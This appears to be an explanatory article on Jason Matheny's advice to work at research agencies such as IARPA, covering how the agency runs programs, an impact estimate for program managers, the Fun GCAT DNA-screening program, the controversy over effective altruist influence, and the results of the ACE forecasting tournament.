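# Jason Matheny's advice to work at government research agencies such as IARPA

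## What does Matheny advise, and what are these agencies?

Jason Matheny advises people who want to reduce global catastrophic risks, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, to work in government, above all in jobs where they would decide which scientific research the government funds. He thinks two to five years is long enough to be useful, and that people don't need to make a career of it.

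From 2015 to 2018, Matheny directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies. He gave the fullest version of the advice while in that post, in a talk at Effective Altruism Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, which uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Matheny (2017) told the audience that government agencies had trouble recruiting even for junior posts with a lot of influence, and had room for many more effective altruists.

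### How Matheny came to the advice

Matheny had planned to be an architect. Near the end of his studies in Chicago, he came across the World Bank's *World Development Report* for 1993, which compared health programs by the cost of each year of healthy life they saved. According to RAND's profile of him, *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), he was struck to read that about 2.5 million people a year were dying of diseases that vaccines prevent. He went into global health instead and worked on malaria, tuberculosis and HIV, mostly in South Asia.

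In 2002 Matheny was working on an HIV prevention program in India when scientists announced that they had built a poliovirus from its chemical constituents, the first virus anyone had made from scratch. He and his colleagues feared that somebody would use the method to recreate smallpox or the 1918 influenza, or to make something worse than nature had. Polio did not worry him much because vaccines for it existed. He began reading about the risks of biotechnology and kept seeing the name of Andrew Marshall, who ran the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's unit for long-range security questions. Matheny emailed him, unsure whether he had the right address, and Marshall invited him to visit. This was Matheny's introduction to national security.

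Matheny's advice goes back to his time at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that studied threats to human survival. He did not think he was especially good at this research, but he thought others, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, were, so he looked for a way to get more money to them. He joined IARPA in 2009, where he worked on detecting biological weapons, then headed a division called the Office of Anticipating Surprise, and then led the agency.

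His later career has also been a series of short spells in different places. He founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and joined the White House in 2021 to lead policy on technology and national security. In July 2022 he became president and chief executive of RAND, a large policy research organisation, and he still held that post in April 2026 (RAND, 2026).

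### IARPA, DARPA and ODNI

IARPA was modeled on the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the older military agency that paid for early work on stealth aircraft and the internet. IARPA belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the 18 US intelligence agencies. ODNI's present director, Jay Clayton, also took charge of the White House's AI portfolio in October 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

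IARPA does no research in-house. Its central figures are program managers, government employees on limited terms who each design a research program, choose outside teams to carry it out and oversee the money. In a 2023 interview for the United States Studies Centre, a research institute at the University of Sydney, Matheny said these terms usually last five years at most. He liked that this makes people aware from their first day that their time is limited. Because the limit applies to each post, Matheny was able to stay at IARPA for about nine years by changing jobs, never spending more than five years in any one of them.

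DARPA and IARPA differ mainly in whom they serve. In Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future*, an interview from November 2023, Matheny estimated that the intelligence agencies are perhaps a tenth the size of the Defense Department. They may need only one or five copies of a device, while an army needs thousands, so IARPA can fund designs that can't be mass-produced. It has also spent more than its sister agencies on psychology, because intelligence work ends in a human judgment about what is likely to happen. That interest led to the ACE forecasting tournament.

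Matheny said that every IARPA program manager also needed a clearance for the most closely held material, while many at DARPA could work with a lower one. Even so, most of IARPA's research is unclassified. Before a program began, staff weighed the benefits of keeping it secret against the drawbacks, which were often large because most academics have no clearance and cannot work on a secret program.

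### How a research program runs

To start a program, a candidate for program manager has to persuade an office director, and then a wider panel, that an idea would change something important if it worked. Matheny described the process as a cross between defending a dissertation and asking a venture capitalist for money. Managers get little training or supervision, and the main measure of their performance is whether the program wins approval.

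The pitch has to answer the Heilmeier questions, a list that George Heilmeier drew up when he was director of DARPA. In substance they are:

1. What is the aim?
2. How do people do this today, and where does current practice fall short?
3. What is new in the approach, and why should it succeed?
4. Who cares, and what difference would success make?
5. What are the risks?
6. How much will it cost?
7. How long will it take, and which midterm and final tests will measure success?

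In *High-Risk/High-Payoff Part 1*, an episode of IARPA's podcast, Rob Rahmer, then an office director at the agency, described how he judges the answers. The aim has to fit the work of intelligence agencies; if it fits the military better, the program may belong at DARPA. On current practice, he expects a search of both open and classified literature, and he pulls some of the cited papers himself when a claim looks odd. He also learned from a colleague that a good proposal should lead some experts to say it can never be done and others to say they are already doing it. The truth is usually somewhere in between, but sometimes DARPA has already done the work or is doing it now, and then IARPA drops the idea.

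Matheny thought a program should have roughly a 5% to 50% chance of success. He had some reservations about this, because research that is cheap, easy and transformative would be the best value of all, but agencies like IARPA tend to pass it over as not hard enough.

As director, he kept the Heilmeier questions and added others about what would happen if a program succeeded. Managers had to estimate how long a rival state, or a terrorist group with the resources of Al Qaeda in the 2000s, would need to turn the technology into a weapon. They also had to consider whether the United States would regret the invention if someone stole it, how foreign intelligence services might misread the program, and whether defensive uses could come before offensive ones. He thought it prudent to assume at least a 10% chance that a given secret technology would be stolen. He also noticed that the Heilmeier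 questions do not require a manager to find out whether somebody else would do the work anyway, but his additions did not require this either.

Once the director approves a pitch, the manager receives a budget and publishes an open call for proposals, known as a broad agency announcement. Companies have recently gained other ways to work with IARPA. *IARPA Launches Solutions Marketplace to Streamline Industry Engagement* (Edwards, 2026) describes an online marketplace that IARPA launched in July 2026, three months after opening five AI programs through prototype agreements, a more flexible kind of contract.

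The manager then funds several teams to work on the same problem in parallel, with the same measures for all of them. Programs typically last three to five years, with a formal review every six months. IARPA hires independent testers to evaluate the teams' work, usually from research centres with steady government funding, so they can report bad results without fear for their income. Testing takes between a quarter and a third of a program's money, an unusually large share for research. Teams and whole programs that fall behind lose their funding. Rahmer's own program, CAUSE, was an attempt to predict cyberattacks. Some of its scores were already below target when it lost access to the data used to check its predictions, and Rahmer recommended to Matheny that IARPA end it.

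The last step is transition, which means handing a result to an agency that will use it. Many technologies never get from a working prototype to equipment that someone can rely on in the field. IARPA therefore involves future users from the start. Catherine Marsh, who became director around the end of 2019, wanted them to back a program before it was approved, and wanted many of them to attend the pitch. Matheny cautioned that users should describe the need and leave the solution to the researchers. His favourite public example is SILMARILS, a program that produced ways to detect traces of explosives and other chemicals from a distance, for instance on the doorknob of a building that nobody can safely enter.

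### The 2017 talk

IARPA was one of several places Matheny recommended to the conference. He limited himself to the parts of government that affect three subjects he knew: global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. For global health, he pointed to the National Institutes of Health and to the Food and Drug Administration, which can speed up new vaccines by offering rewards to their makers. For animal welfare, he named the Department of Agriculture and the state legislatures. His longest list covered catastrophic risks and research funding.

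| Where | What people there can influence |
|---|---|
| IARPA, DARPA, the National Science Foundation and other research funders | Which technical problems receive money, and which teams work on them |
| White House Office of Management and Budget | The budget that the president requests from Congress |
| Congressional appropriations committees | The budget that Congress approves |
| National Security Council | Advice to the president on security, including decisions about war |
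| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Policy on AI, biotechnology and other new technologies |
| Defense Department offices | Long-range strategy, nuclear safety, and defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | Assessments of foreign weapons programs and of the danger of laboratory accidents |

There are two arguments for the jobs on this list. The first is that budget staff and program managers direct far more money than they could ever earn or give away, often early in their careers. Matheny describes program managers as typically in their thirties, with a graduate degree in science or engineering and a few years of laboratory work. His example was John Julias, a biologist whose IARPA program Fun GCAT developed ways to screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that dangerous sequences are not made for anyone who orders them.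 The second argument is that only governments decide whether to go to war or which weapons to field, and a person who wants to affect those decisions has to be near the people who make them. This is the better reason to take a post at the National Security Council or in an intelligence agency, where there is little research money to direct.

Most of the people who worked at IARPA in 2017 were contractors rather than government employees, and Matheny wanted more of them, from computer scientists and biologists to lawyers and philosophers. Rahmer started this way around the end of 2011, as a technical adviser supporting another manager's program. He developed his own pitch with Matheny as one of his mentors, became a program manager and later ran an office. Matheny also recommended think tanks, but said their influence depends on who is in power. The Heritage Foundation was influential with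 the administration at the time, while Brookings and others had been more influential with earlier ones.

Matheny advised people to move between government, industry, universities and charities throughout their careers, because an agency that hires only from government, or straight out of school, never learns how others do things. He suggested that they get to know the staff of the organisation they hope to join, and that they read the published biographies of people whose jobs they would like to have and work out which steps seem to have been critical. Students who had not yet chosen a thesis could study the policy around almost any important technology, since agencies found it very hard to recruit people who knew both the technology and the policy. He ended by asking the audience to contact him, mostly because he needed help.

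### What he added later

Earlier that year, he had already offered career advice to young scientists in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Superforecasters, Software, and Spies* (2017), where he also explained how IARPA picks its projects. In an interview recorded in 2018 and released in IARPA's *Disbelief to Doubt* (2024), he again said he joined the agency because, as a program manager, he could fund a hundred scientists and engineers smarter than himself.

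By 2023 he was talking less about which job to take and more about how to choose a problem and how to behave. He told Statecraft that people overestimate how many others are working on the most important problems and underestimate what they could contribute themselves. As a rough test, he suggested that if a few days of research do not turn up anyone working on a problem, it is probably neglected. He added that a neglected problem is likely to be easier to solve than a popular one that many people have already failed to solve. This conflicts somewhat with his remark in the same interview that research agencies avoid easy problems, even those that remain unsolved only because of neglect. Someone who follows his 2023 advice may therefore find the right problem but fail to persuade IARPA to take it on.

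The other addition to Matheny's advice was kindness. Policies take years to show results, and it is hard to tell what any one member of a group contributed, so people in government advance largely on whether their colleagues trust them. A brilliant but unpleasant programmer can survive in industry because others can measure the work, but Matheny saw much less evidence of such people succeeding in policy. This point was not in the 2017 talk, and it complicates the case for short stints, since trust takes time to build and a two-year term allows little time. Matheny spent nine years at IARPA and Rahmer about twelve, so they had longer to earn trust than most people who take the advice will have.

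## Does directing research money multiply one person's impact?

Matheny told the 2017 conference that he had come to IARPA to multiply his own effort and that of other researchers. For a program manager's job to work this way, five things have to be true:

1. Governments spend heavily on research that bears on catastrophic risks.
2. A single program manager has real freedom over tens of millions of dollars.
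3. A manager who cares about these risks chooses better than the person who would otherwise get the job.
4. Agencies have trouble filling such posts.
5. Somebody uses the research, and it does more good than harm.

The budgets are large. *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that the Defense Department asked for $17.8 billion for science and technology in 2024. Only a small part of such money goes to work on engineered pandemics or nuclear accidents. But the argument depends only on agencies being willing to fund this work when someone proposes it, as IARPA did under Matheny.

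### How much money does one official control?

Matheny's largest figure was for staff at the Office of Management and Budget. He said that even fairly junior people there influence multibillion-dollar decisions, and that a 10% chance of affecting a $10 billion decision is worth $1 billion in expectation (the probability times the amount). He offered this as an illustration, but it is generous because it treats the whole $10 billion as wasted unless the official steps in. A junior official is more likely to shift a small part of it. If that part is 1%, the same 10% chance is worth $10 million.

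80,000 Hours tried to estimate the average by dividing the federal government's discretionary budget, the part that Congress sets each year, by the number of officials at different levels. The text gives that budget as $1.2 trillion, but the published figures match a budget of about $1.7 trillion. The last column below shows the results using $1.2 trillion.

| Group | People | Published budget per person per year | With $1.2 trillion |
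|---|---|---|---|
| All federal employees except postal workers | 2.3 million | $700,000 | $520,000 |
| Federal employees in Washington | 370,000 | $4.6 million | $3.2 million |
| Senior Executive Service and political appointees | 12,000 | $142 million | $100 million |
| Political appointees | 4,000 | $425 million | $300 million |

The method matters more than the correction because, as 80,000 Hours warned, it counts the same dollar once for the appointee, again for the senior official below and again for that official's staff. The figures are therefore closer to an upper bound. The organisation guessed that they greatly overstate the influence of junior people and understate that of senior ones. It used a very simple model to estimate that a federal employee in Washington can expect to spend about 6% of a career in the Senior Executive Service, the top layer of the permanent civil service.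 This makes the table a poor guide to what a young scientist could do in two to five years.

Program managers are an exception because they control large budgets early. Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University, was one at DARPA from 2011 to 2014. Fisher (2021) recalled in *Serving as a DARPA PM* that the agency had roughly 100 program managers and about $3.5 billion a year, or some $35 million each. Her own program, HACMS, cost $80 million over four and a half years. It used formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended, to build systems that are hard to hack. In 2017, a team of professional attackers who already had full access to one part of a helicopter's mission computer tried to break out of it and disrupt the aircraft in flight, with two test pilots on board, but failed.

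Fisher conceived the program, persuaded DARPA to adopt it, chose the researchers and ran it for the first half of its life. But DARPA's leaders questioned her proposal before approving it, a committee of government experts helped her judge the bids, and someone else managed the second half. Managers therefore have real freedom, but only after other people have agreed to the idea. In written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee in July 2020, Bostrom, Belfield and Hilton urged Britain to copy this arrangement in its new research agency, with managers solely responsible for funding decisions and directors able to end failing programs quickly.

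### A worked example

Matheny gave John Julias as his example of a program manager with this kind of freedom. Julias's DNA-screening program, Fun GCAT, had a budget of more than $50 million, but that doesn't mean the job was worth $50 million. The illustrative calculation below assumes that a manager directs $50 million over four years.

- Matheny suggested that money steered by agency directors might be only 10% as effective as money given outside a bureaucracy. If the same discount applies to a program manager, the $50 million is worth $5 million.
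- About a quarter of a program's money goes to testing. Without it, $3.75 million is left.
- Someone else would have spent the money if this manager had not. If this manager spends it 20% better, the difference is $0.75 million.

That is about $190,000 a year, still more than most scientists could give to charity. The second step may also be too strict, because managers use testing to find out which teams to drop. With the testing money included, the answer is $1 million.

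The result depends most on the comparison with the next candidate. Halving the budget, the 10% or the 20% would halve the result, while halving the testing share would raise it only to about $0.88 million. The budget and the testing share come from practice, but the 10% is a round number that Matheny used for the sake of argument, and the 20% has no evidence behind it. The 20% is also the only figure that could plausibly be zero or negative. If the next candidate would have chosen equally well, the manager adds nothing, however large the budget, and a manager who chooses 20% worse destroys $0.75 million of value. If the next candidate would have spent everything on something useless, the manager's contribution is the full $3.75 million.

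### Would the next candidate do as well?

80,000 Hours, which supports the advice, wrote that it did not know how much extra concern for the long-term outcomes of AI would improve on the decisions of a typical talented official. Matheny is more confident that people matter. About a year after he took over RAND, he told Schneider in the interview *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future* that most of the variance in how a project turns out is related to the people working on it. But he was talking about hiring whole teams. A program manager is one person who hires teams to do the work, and good teams might succeed under any competent manager.

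HACMS is better evidence. When Fisher proposed it, the conventional wisdom was that formal methods worked only on toy problems, so another manager would quite likely have proposed something else. Managers at DARPA and IARPA choose which problem to work on, and the worked example misses this by assuming that the manager spends a fixed sum somewhat better or worse on a given problem. If Julias had not pitched DNA screening, IARPA might have spent the $50 million on a sensor or a translation system, and for someone worried about engineered pandemics the difference would be much larger than 20%. But HACMS is one success out of many programs, and this account of it comes from Fisher, who ran it.

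The difficulty of filling these posts ought to help the argument, because it suggests that the next candidate is weaker. 80,000 Hours argued that fewer people compete for influence over a government budget than for salaries high enough to let someone give a lot away. Everyone would like more money, but far fewer people have a personal reason to want that influence, and many of those who could get it prefer the pay and freedom of industry. Matheny said in 2017 that agencies had trouble recruiting, and senior officials later told 80,000 Hours that they struggled to find qualified AI staff. Much of that demand was probably for machine learning engineers, however, and a shortage of engineers doesn't show a shortage of people who want to run a $50 million program.

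If a program manager's post stays empty, the agency can spend the money on somebody else's pitch. It may therefore be fairer to compare a manager's program with the best one the agency turned down, which could be good.

Counting dollars also leaves out part of what officials do. Federal employees told 80,000 Hours that they were seldom responsible for something remarkably good and had more often stopped a policy that would have done unintended harm. The organisation could not check these stories. It also thought the median person who goes into AI policy will have little social impact, but recommended the path because a few might have a great deal.

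### What Fun GCAT produced

Before Fun GCAT, guidance recommended that DNA companies screen orders by looking for the closest match to stretches of 200 base pairs, the units of DNA length. This method took little account of what a sequence does, and it could miss shorter pieces.

The program ran from June 2017 to September 2022, and its five lead teams included Harvard and the research organisation Battelle. According to IARPA's program page, *Fun GCAT*, the teams built software to identify which organism a sequence comes from, what it does and how dangerous it is. IARPA credits them with a 500-fold gain in computing efficiency, stable results on sequences shorter than 50 base pairs, and the discovery of new functions for dozens of virus genes.

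Outside assessments are also favourable. Palya and Nelson (2026), in *ADAPT*, credited the program with three screening tools (FAST-NA, SeqScreen and ThreatSEQ) and with new standard vocabularies for describing how pathogens cause harm. In their view, this work allowed official guidance to move from 200 base pairs to 50. They also thought the program had built a community of experts that kept working together after the funding ended.

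At least one of the tools reached commercial use, which many government research projects never do. FAST-NA began as a method for spotting malicious software in network traffic. Engineers at Raytheon BBN adapted it to DNA and worked with Integrated DNA Technologies, a company that sells synthetic DNA. The company ran the threats that FAST-NA had missed through its own screening system. Extending the method from viruses to bacteria and other organisms was a large job, and the training data grew from about 3 gigabytes to 500. *Development and Transition of FAST-NA Screening Technology* (Beal, Wyschogrod and colleagues, 2021) reports that by the end of 2021, FAST-NA had become a licensed product that DNA companies were starting to deploy.

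The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, later compared six screening tools on 999 DNA fragments, about half of them dangerous. Every tool caught at least 95% of the dangerous fragments, according to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025). Three of the tools were FAST-NA, SeqScreen and one from Battelle. The other three, Aclid, SecureDNA and the Common Mechanism, came from developers outside the program after it had ended.

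This is good news for biosecurity, but it makes Julias's contribution harder to judge. If three other groups could build tools that did about as well on a basic test, DNA companies would probably have had decent screening by 2025 without Fun GCAT. But the later developers may have learned from Fun GCAT. The test also used fragments of 200 base pairs with fairly clear answers, so it did not cover the short and ambiguous sequences that the program was meant to handle. Based on this evidence, I think Fun GCAT brought better screening some years sooner.

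Palya and Nelson pointed out that the field still has no workable definition of a dangerous sequence, and that current tools recognise threats by their resemblance to known ones. AI has made this problem more serious. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) described thousands of AI-redesigned variants of harmful proteins that slipped past screening. After developers updated their software, the tool that had done worst flagged 99% of the most plausible variants, up from 31%. By July 2026, the median DNA company caught about 97% of the dangerous sequences in a basic test set from NIST. Palya and Nelson want a defence or intelligence agency to spend $65 million to $80 million on a successor to Fun GCAT.

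### When the research does harm

The freedom that lets a manager do a lot of good also makes mistakes more harmful. Bostrom and colleagues partly blamed program officers who acted on their own in DARPA's early years for chemicals such as Agent Orange, the herbicide that US forces sprayed in Vietnam. They wanted a standing group to review each program's ethical and social effects before and while it ran. They also passed on an American expert's suggestion that an agency should tell similar agencies its plans and ask whether there is any reason not to go ahead.

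Even defensive work carries this risk. A good catalogue of the functions that make a pathogen dangerous would help DNA companies but also attackers, so Palya and Nelson would restrict access to it. Research that could speed up military AI raises similar worries. Matheny's extra questions about theft and misuse were meant to catch such cases early, and a manager who already worries about catastrophes may take those questions more seriously than most. This is one of the better reasons to think motivation matters, although a worried manager without the right expertise could still miss the danger.

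### The dispute over effective altruist influence

Critics object instead that people with ties to one movement, and often to one funder, should not have this much influence over public policy. The funder is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* investigated the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Some critics feared the fellows would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Others saw a conflict of interest, because Moskovitz had invested in the AI company Anthropic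 and Open Philanthropy had given $30 million to its rival OpenAI. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program did not pursue particular policies or select people for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. However, Open Philanthropy had said in a 2022 document that it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said it valued ideological diversity. Open Philanthropy denied any financial motive and argued that the rules it favoured would cost the largest AI companies most. Supporters and critics agreed that the network had grown because Washington had so few staff who understood the technology.

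The same story involved RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity, to spend at Matheny's discretion. Matheny had also just joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2024) reports another gift of $10.5 million on the same terms, followed by a further $2.5 million. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* mentioned accusations inside RAND that it was pushing an effective altruist agenda. RAND's spokesperson answered that strict rules prevent any funder from influencing its findings. Matheny similarly told Schneider that the sponsor owns the question and RAND owns the results. This answers the charge that donors dictate conclusions, but it doesn't address their influence over which questions RAND studies.

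That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped write President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz claimed that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress, and demanded a list of everyone at RAND who had worked on it. RAND had said that it provided initial recommendations for some provisions. The attacks continued under the next administration. In November 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for turning the public against AI.

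Matheny's hiring of Ben Buchanan has also drawn criticism. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny brought Buchanan from CSET into the White House, where Buchanan helped design limits on chip exports to China that Anthropic later supported. Open Philanthropy had provided almost all of CSET's money. Buchanan said that he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper cautioned that such ties do not prove that donors gave orders, since donors often support people who already agree with them. Matheny brought Buchanan in under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to the government. Fisher went to DARPA under the same law, and in both cases the government reimbursed the university for the salary.

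Both critics and supporters of Matheny's advice assume that an effective altruist in government will make different choices than someone else in the same job would. If the choices were the same, critics would have little to worry about, but there would also be little reason to take the job. If the choices differ, the public can fairly ask whose priorities they reflect. Program managers can defend their choices more easily than congressional fellows can, because they have to win approval for their ideas, invite bids publicly and let independent testers judge the results. A fellow who helps draft a bill faces no comparable test, so the case for disclosure is strongest for fellows.

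## What did the ACE forecasting tournament achieve?

Before he led IARPA, Matheny was one of its program managers. His best-known program was Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a tournament to find better ways of forecasting world events. ACE is a good test of his advice because he chose the problem himself and the researchers he funded published detailed results.

The idea came from *Expert Political Judgment*, a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. Tetlock recalled in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* (Tetlock and Labenz, 2019) that events the experts called 85% likely happened only about 65% to 70% of the time. Matheny told Statecraft that research on human judgment seemed neglected compared with what bad judgment costs. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had cost trillions of dollars, so he thought even one percentage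 point of extra accuracy about such decisions would be worth tens of billions.

The intelligence agencies did not know how good their own forecasts were. Friedman and Zeckhauser pointed out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that the agencies did not systematically check their estimates, so nobody could tell whether they deserved their reputation for getting things wrong. Many officials thought such checks were impossible or unwise. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman reported the same resistance in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, from people who preferred to have an analysis critically reviewed. Vague wording also made forecasts harder to score, since "might happen" can mean a 10% chance or a 90% one. Even so, a researcher who co-wrote one of the few studies to score strategic intelligence forecasts saw reason for "cautious optimism" about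 their quality in the Canadian magazine Policy Options.

### How the tournament worked

IARPA funded five university-based teams to forecast the same events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's leader before 1 January 2012. Other questions covered oil prices, bond yields and clashes in the East China Sea. Each question had a deadline and a checkable outcome. Teams could recruit forecasters and combine their answers however they liked, and IARPA scored the probabilities they gave for each day a question was open. It set yearly accuracy targets and compared the results with the simple average of forecasts from a control group, whose members worked alone and without training.

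Forecasting began in September 2011. After the second year, IARPA stopped funding the rival university groups, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*. The Good Judgment Project came first in all four years, but its first two wins mean more because it was still competing against all its rivals.

Matheny told Harbert, in *IARPA's New Director Wants You to Surprise Him*, that ACE ran from June 2010 to June 2015 and collected over 2 million judgments from more than 20,000 people. The research papers give smaller figures, partly because most of them cover one team or a few years. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, which uses data from a rival team, mentions thousands of forecasters and over a million forecasts. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the Good Judgment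 Project started its first year with 2,246 participants. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied what makes individuals accurate, using 743 people who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events. Matheny's totals are plausible for the whole program, but the best evidence on how to improve forecasts comes from a much smaller group.

### The Brier score

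IARPA measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance of happening, and therefore a 10% chance of not happening. If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. Lower scores are better, and the worst possible score is 2.

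| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 2.00 |

The rule rewards honest forecasts. Lower scores are better, and someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42 by saying so. Saying 100% to look decisive raises the expected score to 0.60, and saying 50% to be cautious raises it to 0.50. The tournament averaged scores over every day a question was open, so it also rewarded people who reached the right answer early.

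### What made the forecasts better

Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project. They recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and required a bachelor's degree and about two hours of tests. The project paid volunteers $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of accuracy. It randomly assigned most of them to different training and working conditions so it could measure what caused any improvement.

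The training took about 45 minutes. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. Some volunteers then worked alone, while others shared news and argued about their reasoning in online teams of up to 15. Mellers and colleagues reported these average Brier scores for the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

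| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training reduced the error of people working alone by about 8%. Teamwork reduced error by 18% without training and by 28% with it. The benefit of training was uneven, and in the first week trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones. But some of the "untrained" people had taken a different course the year before, which probably made the training look less useful than it was. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that over all four years, training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% a year.

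The superforecasters were the top 2% from the first year, 60 people whom the project put into five teams of 12. Their error was half that of untrained people working alone and about two-thirds that of trained ordinary teams. If they had only been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* examined two years and found no such fall in either, so skill accounted for much of the difference.

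Superforecasters worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. They also received a flattering title and talented teammates at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each helped. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues wanted to test how ordinary forecasters would do if told they were exceptional, and how superforecasters would do without the label.

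The largest gain came from the statistics used to combine forecasts. The project gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good track records, then pushed the average away from 50%, a step called extremizing. Tetlock gave the example of a CIA director whose advisers each say there is a 70% chance that Osama bin Laden is in a certain compound. The director's estimate should stay at 70% if they have all read the same report, but it should be higher than 70% if each relies on different evidence, such as satellite images or an informant, because together they have stronger evidence than any one of them has.

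Bayes' rule gives a sense of the size of this effect. Suppose five advisers start from even odds and each reaches 70% using completely separate evidence. Each one's evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they raise the probability to almost 99%. Real forecasters share much of their information, so the project would turn 70% into roughly 85%, about what two fully independent advisers would justify. This lowers the Brier score from 0.18 to about 0.05 if the event happens, but raises it from 0.98 to about 1.45 if it does not. Tetlock admitted that the method did "occasionally crash and burn". Superforecaster teams did not need it because they had already shared what they knew.

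Tetlock and colleagues credited this kind of aggregation with a 35% improvement over a plain average, and recruitment, training and the combination of teams and prediction markets with about 10% each. These figures can't be added because each has a different baseline. The project's best methods beat the control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%, and were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports a lead over the control group of 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Superforecasters also beat IARPA's fourth-year target in the second year.

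The tournament provides less evidence about how well people can forecast the catastrophes that Matheny most wanted to prevent. Its questions stayed open for about 100 days on average, and most concerned events with plenty of precedents. One question, opened in September 2011, was whether a clash in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for such events, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. One miss doesn't show that 20% was a bad forecast, and judging forecasts of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic is harder still. These events are so much rarer than clashes at sea that a tournament would have to run for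 a very long time to show who forecasts them well.

### Did amateurs beat analysts with secrets?

The most famous claim about ACE is that its top forecasters were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified information. The *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius published the claim in November 2013, citing a participant in the project, but the evidence for it is weak.

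IARPA did compare the Good Judgment Project with intelligence analysts, under Seth Goldstein, a later program manager of ACE. The comparison used 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Analysts with clearances used the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where they traded play-money shares in future events and the price of a share served as the group's probability. In *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report that the project's best method of combining forecasts was 34.7% more accurate than the market. They work for the company that grew out of the project, but they acknowledge that the method used ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters, and that there are no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts. Fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when Ignatius wrote his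 column, so he may have relied on earlier results.

The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) found that when the project's volunteers used a prediction market too, they did about as well as the analysts. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. Much of the 34.7% therefore probably came from better statistical methods for combining forecasts. Goldstein's team also picked the winning method after seeing the results, although several other methods came within 2% of it.

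Even a tie is surprising, because the analysts had access to secret information that the volunteers lacked. But it isn't clear that the analysts were forecasting in their own fields. In a reply to the review, one reader said that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble for fun. The reader, who had co-written a white paper on government forecasting, added that people tend to trust secret information more than public information, and that this can make a group with clearances less accurate.

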